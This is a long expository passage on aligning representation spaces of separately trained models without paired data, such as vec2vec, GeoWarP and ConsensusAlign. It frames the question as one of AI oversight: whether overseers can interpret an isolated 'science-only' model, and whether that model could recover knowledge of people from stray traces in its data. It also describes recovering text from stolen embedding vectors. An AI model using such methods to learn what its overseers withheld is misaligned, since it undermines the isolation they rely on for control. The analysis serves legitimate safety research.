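A symmetry is a rearrangement *S* of the data that preserves every distance and every frequency. Leaving the data unchanged always counts as one. Syrota and colleagues prove that the maps that fit both the distances and the frequencies are exactly *g* ∘ *S* ∘ *f*⁻¹, one for each symmetry *S*. The correct map is therefore the only one that fits if and only if the data have no other symmetry besides leaving them unchanged. The triangles had one, two and six symmetries, so one, two and six matchings fitted.

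The proof is short. If *S* is a symmetry, combining it with the map changes nothing that an observer without pairs could measure. Conversely, if two different maps both fit, applying one and then undoing the other rearranges the points while preserving distances and frequencies, so the combination is a symmetry.

Data spread evenly over a sphere are close to the worst case, because every rotation is a symmetry. If the data cluster around one spot, only rotations about that spot and mirror reflections through it remain. Adding a smaller cluster elsewhere leaves a single reflection, and adding another away from the mirror plane removes that too. Syrota and colleagues show that something similar works on any surface that meets their assumptions. An arbitrarily small change to the data's frequencies can remove every symmetry, and once the symmetries are gone, a small enough change can't bring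 one back. Mathematicians call such a property generic. Syrota and colleagues do not claim that almost every dataset lacks symmetries, because there is no standard way to measure what share of all possible distributions has this property.

A near-symmetry can also cause as much error as an exact one. In a test on celebrity photographs, the method failed in 7 of 35 runs, each time by mapping faces to their mirror images. In those runs, it ranked the mirror image first for over 90% of faces and the correct photograph first for at most about 11%. Flipping a photograph preserves distances, and a face is about as likely to look left as right. When the researchers matched by distances alone, the final cost was about 0.01 in both failed and successful runs, so it could not be used to detect the failures.

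Mirror symmetry is also a problem in chemistry, where many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms with the same energy and distances between atoms. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, no zero-pair method could tell the correct map from one that reverses every molecule's handedness. Protein data would avoid this problem because living things build proteins almost entirely from one form of each amino acid. But a symmetry hides only the differences between the things it exchanges. The failed maps, for example, still sent faces to faces. Similarly, if two technicians work identical alternating shifts, a method may be unable to tell which is which but still able to identify both as technicians.

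### The assumptions, tested on a science-only model

Syrota and colleagues tested their method on images and on gene activity in single cells. Nearly every assumption behind the theorem fits a science-only model poorly, though some of the mismatches are harmless.

One assumption is that the data lie near a smooth surface of limited extent, where a path along the surface connects any two points. Atoms in a crystal can shift continuously, but no smooth path of real molecules leads from ethanol to benzene, and surnames and code comments are discrete too. This probably matters little for uniqueness, because the argument about symmetries works just as well for a finite set of points, as in the triangle example. But the proof that symmetries are rare does depend on smoothness.

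The data must also cover the whole surface, since a model learns only the parts that its data cover. A large scientific dataset may come close to full coverage for bonds and pressures, but the developers have tried to prevent this for anything to do with people.

Measurement noise has to be small enough that each observation has one nearest point on the surface, its noise-free version, and an encoder should respond only to that point. If a stray trace such as the Friday pattern in the instrument logs counts as noise, a model that meets this assumption doesn't represent it, so there is nothing to translate. If the pattern counts as part of the surface, the other model has to contain it too, in the same proportion.

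Each model must give different vectors to different data points, and nearby vectors to nearby points. Scientific models often violate this condition by design. For example, a network that reads only the distances between atoms gives the same vector to a molecule and its mirror image, so no map from its vectors to another model's can recover the difference. Edamadaka and colleagues found interatomic potentials that gave similar, uninformative vectors to unfamiliar molecules, which is more worrying because nobody designed that loss.

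The assumption that the correct map preserves distances holds only if both models assign the same distance to every pair of data points. Straight-line distances between vectors generally don't satisfy this, because training can stretch one region of a space and squeeze another without affecting how well the model works. Syrota and colleagues therefore measure distance by how much the output changes. They move a short way through the representation space, decode the vectors along the path, and add up the changes in the decoded data. For models of handwritten digits trained with different assumptions about how vectors should spread out, these distances had a correlation above 0.97 between models, compared with 0.71 for straight-line distances. The method found the right partner for 95.5% of test digits with output-based distances, but for only 2.6% when it used straight-line distances throughout.

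Both digit models produce pixels, so a change in one model's output has an obvious equivalent in the other's. The same might be true of a language model and a chemistry model that both write molecules as SMILES strings. It is not true of an instrument model that predicts voltages and a model that predicts English words, and the theorem does not provide a way to convert changes in one output into changes in the other.

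### When only part of the subject matter overlaps

The most important assumption is that both models describe the same data-generating process, with the same surface and the same frequencies, though they don't need to share any training examples. Syrota and colleagues trained models on separate halves of a collection of lung cells and then matched them without pairs. They found the correct partner for up to 38% of 10,000 held-out cells, where guessing would find 0.01%, and the right cell type for about nine in ten. But the halves were random samples of one tissue from the same four donors, so they had nearly the same distribution. The developers of a science-only model violate this assumption by design, because they set out to make its data different from what people write.

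A single extra concept in one model can make the translation ambiguous. Suppose the chemistry model's three concepts still form a 3-4-5 triangle, which has no symmetry, and the language model has the same three concepts plus "operator", at the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle. Any three corners of this rectangle form a 3-4-5 triangle. Of the 24 ways to place the chemistry model's concepts on three of the four corners, four preserve every distance, and three of those wrongly match "operator" to a chemistry concept. An "operator" placed at random would almost never cause such an exact coincidence, but distances in real models agree only roughly, and with thousands of extra concepts some near-coincidences are likely.

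Differences in how often concepts appear can force wrong matches even if every concept has a counterpart. Suppose 90% of the chemistry model's data concern metals and 10% alcohols, while a language model's text is split evenly between them. The standard Gromov-Wasserstein problem requires the matching to use all the data on both sides, so at least 40% of the total must pair metals with alcohols, however clearly the two groups differ in shape. Variants of the problem allow some data to stay unmatched, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

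The correct map isn't defined for a concept that is absent from one model's data. Overseers could still fit a rotation to molecules, which both models represent, and apply it to the rest of the space to compute where "operator" should sit in the chemistry model. But that position is meaningful only if the chemistry model has learned the concept and arranged it relative to molecules as human language does, and the theorem doesn't guarantee either.

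### Why separately trained models share structure

So far we have assumed that distances are shared. Two theories from 2026 offer explanations for why they are, and both are relevant to partial overlap.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that sentences have hidden layers of causes. They invented pairs of artificial languages in which each sentence grows from a single symbol. Rules replace every symbol with two others, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. The two languages in a pair share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but differ in the lower ones, which stand for vocabulary and local grammar. Two sentences are translations of each other if they grew from the same upper symbols.

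For such languages, the best way to predict the next token is known exactly. The predictor works up the tree from the tokens it has read, estimating the hidden symbols at each level, and then works back down to the next token. If a network carries out these steps layer by layer, its middle layers hold its estimates of the upper symbols, which are the part that the languages share. Doshi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the artificial languages and found this pattern. Translated sentences had the most similar neighbours in the middle layers, even when a separate network was trained on each language. The similarity weakened as they reduced the number of shared levels from three to one. An ordinary language model, OLMo-3-7B, showed the same pattern across its layers for English and Polish.

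On this account, models resemble one another to the extent that their data share hidden causes and the models need those causes to make predictions. This is a mild problem for isolation. A laboratory's working week is a hidden cause of both its instrument logs and its staff's emails, so a network trained on the logs could learn a representation of "weekend" similar to a language model's. However, networks in this setting learn the rules from the bottom of the tree upwards and need more examples to get further up, so a few stray traces would support only a shallow inference.

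Doshi and colleagues also distinguish having similar neighbours from using the same coordinates. When they trained one network on both languages, the languages came to share coordinates only if the training data contained enough sentences that mixed them. A comment in a control script is a similar mixture, because it puts human language beside machine instructions. The theory suggests that occasional comments wouldn't be enough, but we can't work out from invented grammars how many would be.

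Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, reach a sharper result for a different kind of training. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene, by giving the inputs in each pair similar vectors while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out. If one model is trained on photographs and another on captions, and the pairs in both datasets relate the same states of the world with the same probabilities, then both models solve the same optimisation problem in different coordinates. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, the two models' representations must be rotations of each other.

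They also bound the damage when the pairs differ. Let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be tables of how strongly each model's training pairs link every two states of the world. After the best rotation, the typical distance between the two models' vectors for one state is at most

(2√2 / δ) · ‖*K*₁ − *K*₂‖,

with ‖·‖ as in the formula for CKA. The quantity δ measures how far the weakest pattern that the model keeps stands out from the strongest one that it drops. In 300 random toy worlds the actual error never exceeded 18% of this bound, so the formula is pessimistic. Its form still suggests what survives a mismatch. Strong patterns that stand well clear of the rest are safe, and weak ones near the cut-off may not match at all. In a model of molecules, anything about operators would almost certainly be a weak pattern.

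Balestriero and LeCun also show that no rotation can match details that only one kind of data contains, such as the viewpoint of a photograph or the choice of words in a caption. Every dimension that a model uses for such details adds to the mismatch. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to describing a science-only model, but it still does not fit well because its bound assumes that the same states of the world appear equally often in both models' data. States that involve people barely occur in scientific data.

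### A unique answer can still be hard to find

The conditions that most favour a simple map also make it hard to find. JEPAs typically spread their vectors so that the cloud has the same variance in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the averages and variances of such clouds, and the correlations between their dimensions, contain no information about which rotation links them. Some other training methods push the vectors towards an even spread over a sphere. Syrota and colleagues point out that, with straight-line distances, this spread is fully symmetric, so every rotation fits. A designer might even create such symmetry on purpose. Any clue to the rotation has to come from finer irregularities in the cloud's shape.

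Even when structure determines the correct translation, an algorithm still has to find it. The Gromov-Wasserstein problem is non-convex, and its objective has many local minima. A standard algorithm improves a starting guess step by step until it reaches one of these minima, which may not be the best solution. Syrota and colleagues put three unequal clusters on a sphere, so that only one rotation was correct, and ran such an algorithm on up to 256 selected points. At every number of points they tried, between four and eight of the ten runs ended more than 90 degrees from the correct rotation.

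Syrota and colleagues' remedy begins with an easier problem. They describe each point by its distances to all the others, without recording which distance belongs to which point, and match points with similar descriptions. In the 3-4-5 triangle, Q has the distances 3 and 4, P has 3 and 5, and R has 4 and 5, so each description identifies its point. This problem has no false valleys, but it can fail on data that have no symmetry, because two points may share a description by coincidence. They therefore change it gradually into the full problem. On the sphere, no run with eight or more points ended more than 90 degrees off. They have no proof that this method always finds the correct answer.

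The amount of data matters too. If the two clouds come from exactly the same observations in an unknown order, three or more points almost always suffice for a unique match, even when the underlying distribution is symmetric, because a random sample has irregularities. This is of little use to overseers, because if they had shown both models the same molecules, they would already know the pairing. For separate samples, Syrota and colleagues prove only that the best matching approaches the correct one as the samples grow, and they can't say how fast. The method also takes a lot of compute, with about 810 GPU-hours per model needed to compute the distances between 15,000 photographs.

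Overseers could pay that price, but the science-only model, which lacks the other cloud, couldn't run this search however unique the answer.

### Whether a matching structure gives a meaning

The mathematician Max Newman raised an older doubt about getting meaning out of structure. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1927 that we know mostly the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among things rather than the things themselves. Newman objected in 1928 that this is close to knowing nothing, because given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that form any pattern. So someone who claims that the world has a certain structure is claiming little more than how many things it contains.

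For the same reason, the existence of a translation map is nearly trivial unless we restrict the type of map. The symmetry theorem avoids this problem because it concerns maps that preserve particular distances and frequencies, which the data and the trained models fix. That seems a good but limited answer to Newman.

However, a perfect structural match can't prove that two models describe the same data. Three villages might lie 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart. Exactly one matching between the villages and the chemistry model's three concepts preserves every distance, but it means nothing. The theorem depends on the assumption that both models describe the same data, and with a science-only model that assumption is in doubt.

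*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes a related argument against the claim that models converge on reality, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. Correlation alone can't establish that the state means "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in bad light". Similarity scores are built from correlations, so they have the same problem. Landau and Keren favour theories that tie a state's meaning to its function, which is what the rest of the system uses it for. A state can acquire a function through learning as well as evolution, so these theories can apply to a trained network.

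The quantity in the chemistry model that rises late on Friday might represent the operators going home, the fifth day since calibration, or the building cooling after the heating switches off. A translation map could match it to "operators going home" because that is the nearest concept in human language. If the model uses the quantity only to predict instrument drift, then on a functional theory it represents drift, and the overseers have mistaken it for a representation of people.

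Overseers can test the candidate meanings without settling the philosophy, because the candidates predict different things in unusual weeks. They could give the model logs from a week in which Friday was a public holiday, or edit the temperatures and leave the timestamps alone, and see which of these changes the quantity.

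## Experiments that translate between models with no known pairs

Researchers had been translating between representation spaces without known pairs for years, starting with words, before Syrota and colleagues proved their theorem about when structure alone determines the translation.

### Translating words without a dictionary

A word embedding gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. If English and Spanish embeddings have roughly the same shape, a rotation that aligns them also works as a dictionary. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, an influential 2018 paper by Alexis Conneau and colleagues, presents a way to find such a rotation. The method uses a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to tell rotated English vectors from real Spanish ones. Training adjusts the rotation until the discriminator can no longer separate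 them, and a further step then pairs up the words and refines the fit. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes a second family of methods that search directly for the best pairing, without a discriminator.

Anders Søgaard and colleagues reported in the same year that unsupervised word translation can fail on distant languages. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, cite a study of English embeddings from different algorithms as evidence that these searches can also fail within a single language, even when a linear map exists.

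*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) points out that words also have advantages that other data lack. A vocabulary is a fairly small, closed list, most words have a counterpart in the other language, and a method can use word frequencies and words that both languages share. Two collections of sentences may have no sentences in common. Molecules and instrument logs resemble sentences in this respect, so the results for sentences are a better guide to a science-only model than the results for words.

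### How vec2vec translates sentences

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a security problem in which a thief steals a database of vectors but has neither the texts behind them nor the encoder (the model that turned each text into a vector). The thief has another encoder and knows roughly what kind of texts they are, such as English prose. If the thief can translate the stolen vectors into the space of this other encoder, existing tools can extract information about the texts.

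Their system, vec2vec, consists of small neural networks arranged around a shared space. Each encoder has an input adapter, which carries its vectors into the shared space, and an output adapter, which carries vectors back out. A common network sits between them. The translation from encoder 1 to encoder 2 is

*F*₁ = *B*₂ ∘ *T* ∘ *A*₁,

where *A*₁ is the first encoder's input adapter, *T* is the common network and *B*₂ is the second encoder's output adapter. If a vector leaves through the output adapter of its own encoder instead, it should come out unchanged, and training penalises any difference.

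Nobody can train these networks on correct translations, because there are no known pairs. Jha and colleagues rely on three indirect requirements.

An adversarial loss makes the two clouds of vectors coincide. Discriminators learn to separate translated vectors from the target encoder's own, and to separate the two encoders' vectors within the shared space, while the adapters learn to make both tasks harder. Matching the clouds doesn't determine where each text ends up within them. If questions about football and questions about geology occupied regions of similar shape, a map that swapped the two topics could still satisfy the loss.

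Cycle consistency requires that a vector translated into the other space and back end up close to where it started, so that *F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) ≈ *x*. A map that sends different texts to the same vector fails this test. A map that consistently swaps two topics still passes, since football becomes geology and then football again.

The third loss preserves pairwise similarities, so two texts whose vectors have a large inner product before translation should also have one afterwards. Football questions are close to questions about other sports, so a swap would put them next to the wrong neighbours. When Jha and colleagues removed the similarity loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space, the share of correct matches for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to zero.

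### Near-perfect matching, with conditions

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per encoder, and no passage went to both encoders. The passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. To test a translator, they took 8,192 new texts at a time, translated each text's vector from one encoder to the other, and checked whether the nearest of the second encoder's own 8,192 vectors belonged to the same text. In the 20 directions of translation among five encoders, the nearest vector was the right one 82% to 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in 16 of the directions.

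Six of those 20 directions were easy because they linked encoders built on the same earlier network, BERT. For these pairs, the nearest vector was correct at least 99% of the time without any translation. The other 14 directions are the real test, because untranslated vectors did no better than chance on them. vec2vec still scored between 82% and 100% on these, which is strong evidence of recovery for general-purpose encoders of English text.

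Accuracy was much lower when the researchers used the same Wikipedia-trained networks to translate medical records. In the 14 harder directions, the top match among 8,192 patient records was correct between 1% and 60% of the time. The translations preserved a record's approximate position better than its identity. In one direction, only 8% of top matches were correct, but the right record ranked 346th on average, compared with about 4,096th by chance.

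The researchers also tried to read diagnoses from the translated vectors by comparing them with the vectors of 2,673 disease descriptions. In the harder directions, at least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when no translation was needed. Some of the diseases never appear in the training passages, so the translation carries over to new concepts to some extent, though it loses most of the detail.

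Results were weaker again for CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. Jha and colleagues gave it only text, but accuracy still ranged from almost zero to 72%, depending on the other encoder and the direction of translation. The difference in training made some translations fail even though both encoders received the same kind of input.

Translation accuracy depends heavily on the number of vectors. For one pair of encoders, the researchers kept a million vectors from one side and varied the number from the other. Top-1 accuracy, the share of texts whose nearest vector was the right one, was 0.01 with 10,000 vectors, 0.81 with 50,000 and 0.92 with a million. With 10,000, the translator could hardly ever identify a particular text, but it had learned something, since the right vector's average rank was about 1,460 out of 8,192.

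The published figures for vec2vec are also the best of several training runs, because adversarial training is unstable. When Schnaus and colleagues reran vec2vec and averaged the runs, it performed at or near chance in five of ten translation directions between the same encoders. They used 250,000 passages per side instead of a million, which may explain some of the gap. A thief with no known pairs might not be able to tell which run was best.

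### Matching clusters first

Dar hypothesised that a linear map is enough, and replaced the adversarial training with a much simpler procedure. It first sorts each encoder's vectors into about 20 clusters. Even if two collections of passages share no sentences, both will have clusters for recurring themes such as sport or medicine. The procedure then tabulates the similarities between cluster centres within each space and searches for the pairing of centres that makes the two tables agree best, as in the triangle puzzle but with about 20 points instead of three.

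The matched centres then serve as anchors, so nobody has to supply any. The method describes every vector by its similarity to the centres, as Li and Walsh did with their known anchor atoms, and pairs it with the average of the most similar vectors from the other model. It fits a rotation to these provisional pairs and improves it through further rounds of matching and fitting. Dar reports that mini-vec2vec needs about 60,000 samples, where vec2vec used two million, and that it runs on an ordinary processor. In the rerun by Schnaus and colleagues, mini-vec2vec was close to perfect on average for the same text encoders.

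Schnaus and colleagues then asked whether this would work between images and text. Some of them had earlier contributed to a method called Blind Match, which averages all the photographs of each class, such as dogs or lorries, and matches the averages to the class names by their distances. That method still needs someone to sort the photographs. Their new method, GeoWarP, takes two unsorted piles, one of image vectors and one of caption vectors. It looks for a rotation *W* and a pairing *P* that together minimise

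Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) ‖*W* *x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is an image vector, *y*ⱼ is a caption vector, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is above zero only if the method has paired them. Either half of the problem is easy given the other. If the pairs are known, a standard formula gives the best rotation, and if the rotation is known, a standard algorithm gives the best pairs. GeoWarP alternates between the two. A random start leads nowhere useful, so it first matches 30 cluster centres on each side, choosing the pairing with the highest CKA. It repeats this on 30 random samples and averages the results.

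### How good a zero-pair translation of images is

The researchers tested seven vision models and three language models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. They gave the vision models the photographs from half of the items and the language models the captions from the other half, so no photograph's own caption was included. They scored the translations by FOSCTTM, the share of candidates that rank above the true match. A perfect translation scores 0 and chance is 0.5.

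GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, where the score is the share of wrong captions ranked above the right one. Vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP, which trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006. With about 40,500 test captions, GeoWarP ranked roughly 6,200 wrong captions above the right one on average, while CLIP ranked about two dozen above it.

The translation usually identifies the kind of scene but not the particular photograph, which can still be useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the translated vectors matched the right class name 47% of the time on average, compared with 10% by guessing. Schnaus and colleagues also connected captions to an image generator that had never seen text. With one of the language models and no pairs, the generated images matched their captions on 55% of automatic questions, compared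 with 27% for an arbitrary map and 84% for the real photographs.

When the photographs came from one collection and the captions from another, the average error rose only to 0.236, and much of that increase came from a single language model. GeoWarP therefore doesn't depend on a hidden pairing between two halves of the same dataset, though both collections cover everyday scenes.

Schnaus and colleagues found that cluster centres agree much more strongly across images and text than the items within a cluster do. This result, like the success of matching by clusters, seems to conflict with *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which found that agreement about neighbours survives calibration better than global agreement. The findings can both be true, since Schnaus and colleagues point out that the earlier paper was mainly about whether agreement grows with model size, while they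 compared how much agreement there is. The amount matters more for isolation, and what these models share most is a coarse map of topics.

This is the most worrying result so far for anyone relying on isolation. The way a vision model groups photographs partly reveals which words go with them, even though the model has never read a word. But it has seen many photographs of the things those words describe, including people, so the result may not carry over to a science-only model trained on molecules.

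### Scientific and medical data

Schnaus and colleagues also tried 14 pairs of representations, mostly from science and medicine. The table gives each pair's CKA, which they computed using the true pairing, and the error of the translation, which they fitted without it.

| The two sides | CKA | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Two text encoders, Wikipedia passages | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Two interatomic potentials, crystals | 0.89 | 0.00 |
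| Brain scans (fMRI) of two people | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility, blood cells | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility, four cell lines | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins of cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Gene activity in human and in mouse cells | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Tissue slides and gene activity, kidney cancer | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Mass spectra and molecular structures | 0.19 | 0.47 |
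| Cell images and gene activity after treatment | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Tissue slides and MRI scans, brain tumours | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Tissue slides and CT scans | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Brain recordings (MEG) and words | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Galaxy images and spectra | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The near-perfect result for interatomic potentials comes from translating between the small and medium versions of the same MACE network, so it is less impressive than it looks. It still shows that two science-only models can be similar enough to translate between without known pairs.

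The last six rows are at or near chance. Three of them had only 123 to 168 matched items each, so they are weak evidence about whether translation would work with a larger sample. The mass spectra and galaxy tests had about 30,000 items each, so lack of data can't explain their failure. In these tests, the two sides are arranged differently. Duraphe and colleagues found that the neighbour overlap of astronomy models generally rises with capacity, but that trend evidently doesn't guarantee enough shared structure to translate between galaxy images and spectra.

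Mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments, matter most for a science-only model because they resemble the instrument records of the hypothetical chemistry company. Even within chemistry, GeoWarP could not match spectra to structures. However, the structures were represented by fixed fingerprints of chemical fragments, not by a trained network, and a learned representation might fit the spectra better.

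A high CKA doesn't guarantee success either. Gene activity and surface proteins had the highest CKA in the table, but the error varied widely between runs. With the four cell lines, GeoWarP separated the groups cleanly but matched two of them to each other's counterparts. A near-symmetry produces this kind of swap, which can't be detected from the clean separation.

Across all 14 pairs, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in error. But calculating CKA requires matched items, so someone without pairs can't use it to decide whether to trust a translation. Schnaus and colleagues say nobody yet has a reliable way to judge this from two unpaired clouds.

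### Pooling several encoders

Yin and colleagues found GeoWarP fragile. They ran it on COCO for all 21 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using five random starts per pairing, and counted any run with an error above 0.05 as a failure. GeoWarP failed in 68 of 105 runs. The word-translation methods VecMap and MUSE, the latter by Conneau and colleagues, each failed in all 105.

Their own method, ConsensusAlign, uses information that the pairwise methods ignore. If seven vision models all process the same photographs, then the pairing among those seven is known exactly, and the same holds for language models that read the same captions. Only the link between photographs and captions is missing. ConsensusAlign joins the seven vectors for each photograph into one long vector, compresses it to 768 numbers, and does the same for the captions. It then runs GeoWarP's search once, between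 the two pooled spaces, to find a single rotation *C*. The translation from any one vision model to any one language model is

*W* = *Q* *C* *R*ᵀ,

where *Q* carries the vision model's vectors into the image pool and *Rᵀ* carries the result out of the text pool into the language model's space. Both of these maps come from known pairs within one kind of data.

Failures fell from 68 to none, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.0099. A rotation fitted on more than 41,000 true pairs had an average error of 0.0036. Among the 40,500 test captions, the right one ranked about 400th on average without any pairs and about 150th with the rotation fitted on true pairs. The search took 36 minutes on one 20-core processor, so computing power is not an obstacle where the structure is good enough.

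Pooling probably helps because it dilutes each model's peculiarities. The two pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, higher than any individual pairing. Adding more models doesn't always help, however. Two versions of a vision model were arranged differently from the others and caused some larger pools to fail. Yin and colleagues fixed this by giving such outliers less weight.

ConsensusAlign also did well on English and Chinese, a pair of distant languages. With five encoders for each language and separate halves of a 30,000-sentence collection of TED talks, the error was 0.0018. In one run, the top match for an English sentence was its Chinese translation 89.5% of the time, against 92.9% for a map fitted on true pairs. The earlier failures on distant languages still stand, since they concerned single words and older embeddings. The English and Chinese text also covered the same subjects in the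 same proportions, a condition that matters a lot in Syrota and colleagues' theorem.

### A map exists and the search prefers a wrong one

ConsensusAlign failed on two kinds of scientific data, one of them close to the case of a science-only model. Yin and colleagues tried to match models of molecules to encoders of the accompanying text. A rotation fitted on the true pairs had an error of only 0.056, so a fairly good translation map exists. Without pairs, the error was 0.524, slightly worse than guessing. Radiology images and their text gave a similar result, with an error of 0.15 with pairs and 0.51 without.

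A longer search would not have fixed this. The method looks for the map that makes the two clouds overlap best, and the clouds for molecules and text differ enough that wrong maps scored higher than the maps fitted on true pairs. In many of the COCO failures, the better map did score higher, but the search missed it. Someone might find a better criterion, but this is the clearest case yet of a map that exists but that the method could not find without known pairs, and it concerns chemistry and human language.

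Comparing the matches that a translation produces with those from translations between other models can detect such failures. On COCO, this comparison separated good maps from bad ones far better than the search's own score did, and on molecules it correctly gave the maps no support. But it needs several models on each side.

### What every method needed

The translations between language models, or between images and text, used thousands of vectors from each space, and often tens of thousands or more. vec2vec was nearly useless with 10,000 vectors from one side. ConsensusAlign worked with about 41,000 photographs and as many captions, and with just under 10,000 of each from a smaller collection. It failed when fitted from scratch on two collections with fewer than 7,500 of each. Smaller samples sometimes gave a coarse result, as with the four cell lines, where each side had about 520 cells.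 A scientific dataset might contain far fewer stray traces than that, perhaps only a surname and a comment about a pump.

The two spaces also had to cover similar subject matter. Both held Wikipedia passages, or both held talks, or one held everyday photographs and the other held descriptions of everyday scenes. None of the experiments removed a topic from one space and then used the other to find where it belonged. A science-only model would have to do this to locate the human concepts missing from its data.

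An outside algorithm with access to both spaces produced every translation. Researchers wrote the algorithm, gave it the two sets of vectors, chose its settings and checked its output against held-back pairs. Overseers could do the same with a science-only model and a language model.

No experiment here has the restricted model do the translating. The encoders only turn inputs into vectors, and none of them receives the other model's vectors or searches for a map between the two sets.

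## Experiments on how many known pairs a translation needs

ConsensusAlign could not match molecules to text without known pairs, although a rotation fitted on all the true pairs worked fairly well. Overseers can work between these extremes because they can look up the names of at least some molecules. A science-only model might also have a few known pairs, if the stray traces in its data can serve as pairs. How much either gains depends on how many pairs a translation needs.

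### Describing an item by its similarity to anchors

One way to use anchors is to replace an item's coordinates with its similarities to the anchors, as Li and Walsh did for atoms. Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced these relative representations in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022).

The two toy models of ethanol, methanol and benzene, which differed by a quarter turn, show how this works. Suppose the first model also places toluene, a close relative of benzene, at (0.28, 0.96), so the second places it at (−0.96, 0.28). Someone who knows only which of the second model's vectors stand for ethanol and benzene can identify the vector (−0.96, 0.28) from its inner products with those two. They are 0.28 with ethanol, (0, 1), and 0.96 with benzene, (−1, 0). In the first model, toluene has the same two inner products, while methanol has 0.96 and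 0.28, so the unknown vector is toluene.

The match is exact because a rotation leaves every angle unchanged. Networks trained on the same data from different random starts differ by roughly this kind of transformation, so Moschella and colleagues were able to join part of one network to part of another without further training. Models trained on different kinds of data usually differ in other ways too. If the second model also stretched the benzene direction to twice its length, toluene's list in that model would become (0.14, 0.99). This is still much closer to toluene's original list than to methanol's, but the error could be large enough to confuse toluene with a closely related molecule.

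### How many anchors an ideal space requires

In a flat space of *k* dimensions, a point's distances to *k* + 1 anchors determine its position, as long as no flat subspace with fewer dimensions contains all the anchors. In a plane, for example, the distance to one anchor places the point on a circle around that anchor. The distance to a second anchor narrows the position to the two points where the circles cross, and the distance to a third anchor that isn't on the line through the first two determines which point is correct.

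The general proof starts from the squared distance between a point *x* and an anchor *a*ᵢ:

‖*x* − *a*ᵢ‖² = ‖*x*‖² − 2⟨*x*, *a*ᵢ⟩ + ‖*a*ᵢ‖².

Subtracting one anchor's equation from each of the others removes the term ‖*x*‖². This leaves *k* linear equations for the *k* coordinates of *x*, which have exactly one solution if the anchors are in general position. The toy case needed only two anchors in a plane because the models also share an origin, which acts as a third anchor.

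By this count, 6 anchors would be enough for the small molecules of QM9, for which Edamadaka and colleagues estimated about 5 dimensions. Nine would be enough for materials near equilibrium (about 8 dimensions), and 11 for the more varied collections (about 10 dimensions).

Real spaces require more known pairs because those estimates count directions along a surface that may curve through a space with hundreds of dimensions. On a crumpled sheet, two places far apart along the paper can have the same straight-line distances to three anchors. The rotation is also harder to determine than a single point. In a space of 768 dimensions, typical of the models in these experiments, ten pairs determine what the rotation does to ten directions and leave it undetermined in the other 758. Distances in two models also agree only roughly, so extra anchors help average out the errors.

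Anchors picked at random are also partly redundant. Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, point out that many of them lie along the same few dominant directions, so a list of similarities counts those directions several times. Kordes and Dorent give these directions less weight, but this correction is limited because it relies more on the remaining directions, which the anchors measure worst.

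The count also holds only if the anchors span the part of the space that matters. Suppose the toy models have a third axis that represents something about people, and that ethanol and benzene are both at zero on it. Two instrument records at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) have opposite values on that axis, but both have the list (0.6, 0). Adding a thousand more molecules at zero on the third axis would not separate them. Overseers could therefore translate chemistry very well and still be unable to locate "operator".

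### Starting small and finding more anchors

Methods that succeed with few anchors usually use them to find more. In *Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data* (2017), Mikel Artetxe and colleagues fitted a map on only 25 word pairs, used it to translate the rest of the vocabulary, fitted a better map on the resulting dictionary, and repeated the process. The results were comparable to those of methods that started with much larger dictionaries. A list of numerals, which are also abundant in scientific data, worked as the starting dictionary too, because the languages wrote them the same way.

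Irene Cannistraci and colleagues applied a similar idea to relative representations in *Bootstrapping parallel anchors for relative representations* (2023). Their method repeatedly matches items in two spaces by their similarity to the current anchors and uses the matches to find new anchors. They tested it only within one kind of data and between languages.

Without such a step, relative representations needed many known pairs to link images and text. Kordes and Dorent report that ASIF, a method that compares each new item directly with a stored set of anchors, uses 1.6 million pairs. With 10,000 pairs, it classified only 18% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

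### Photographs and captions with up to 1,000 pairs

Schnaus and colleagues adapted GeoWarP to use known pairs in both of its stages. The pairs help decide which cluster centres belong together, and the method uses them again each time it refits the rotation. In each refit, the known pairs together have about as much weight as all the provisional pairs, so ten known pairs can count for as much as 10,000 provisional ones.

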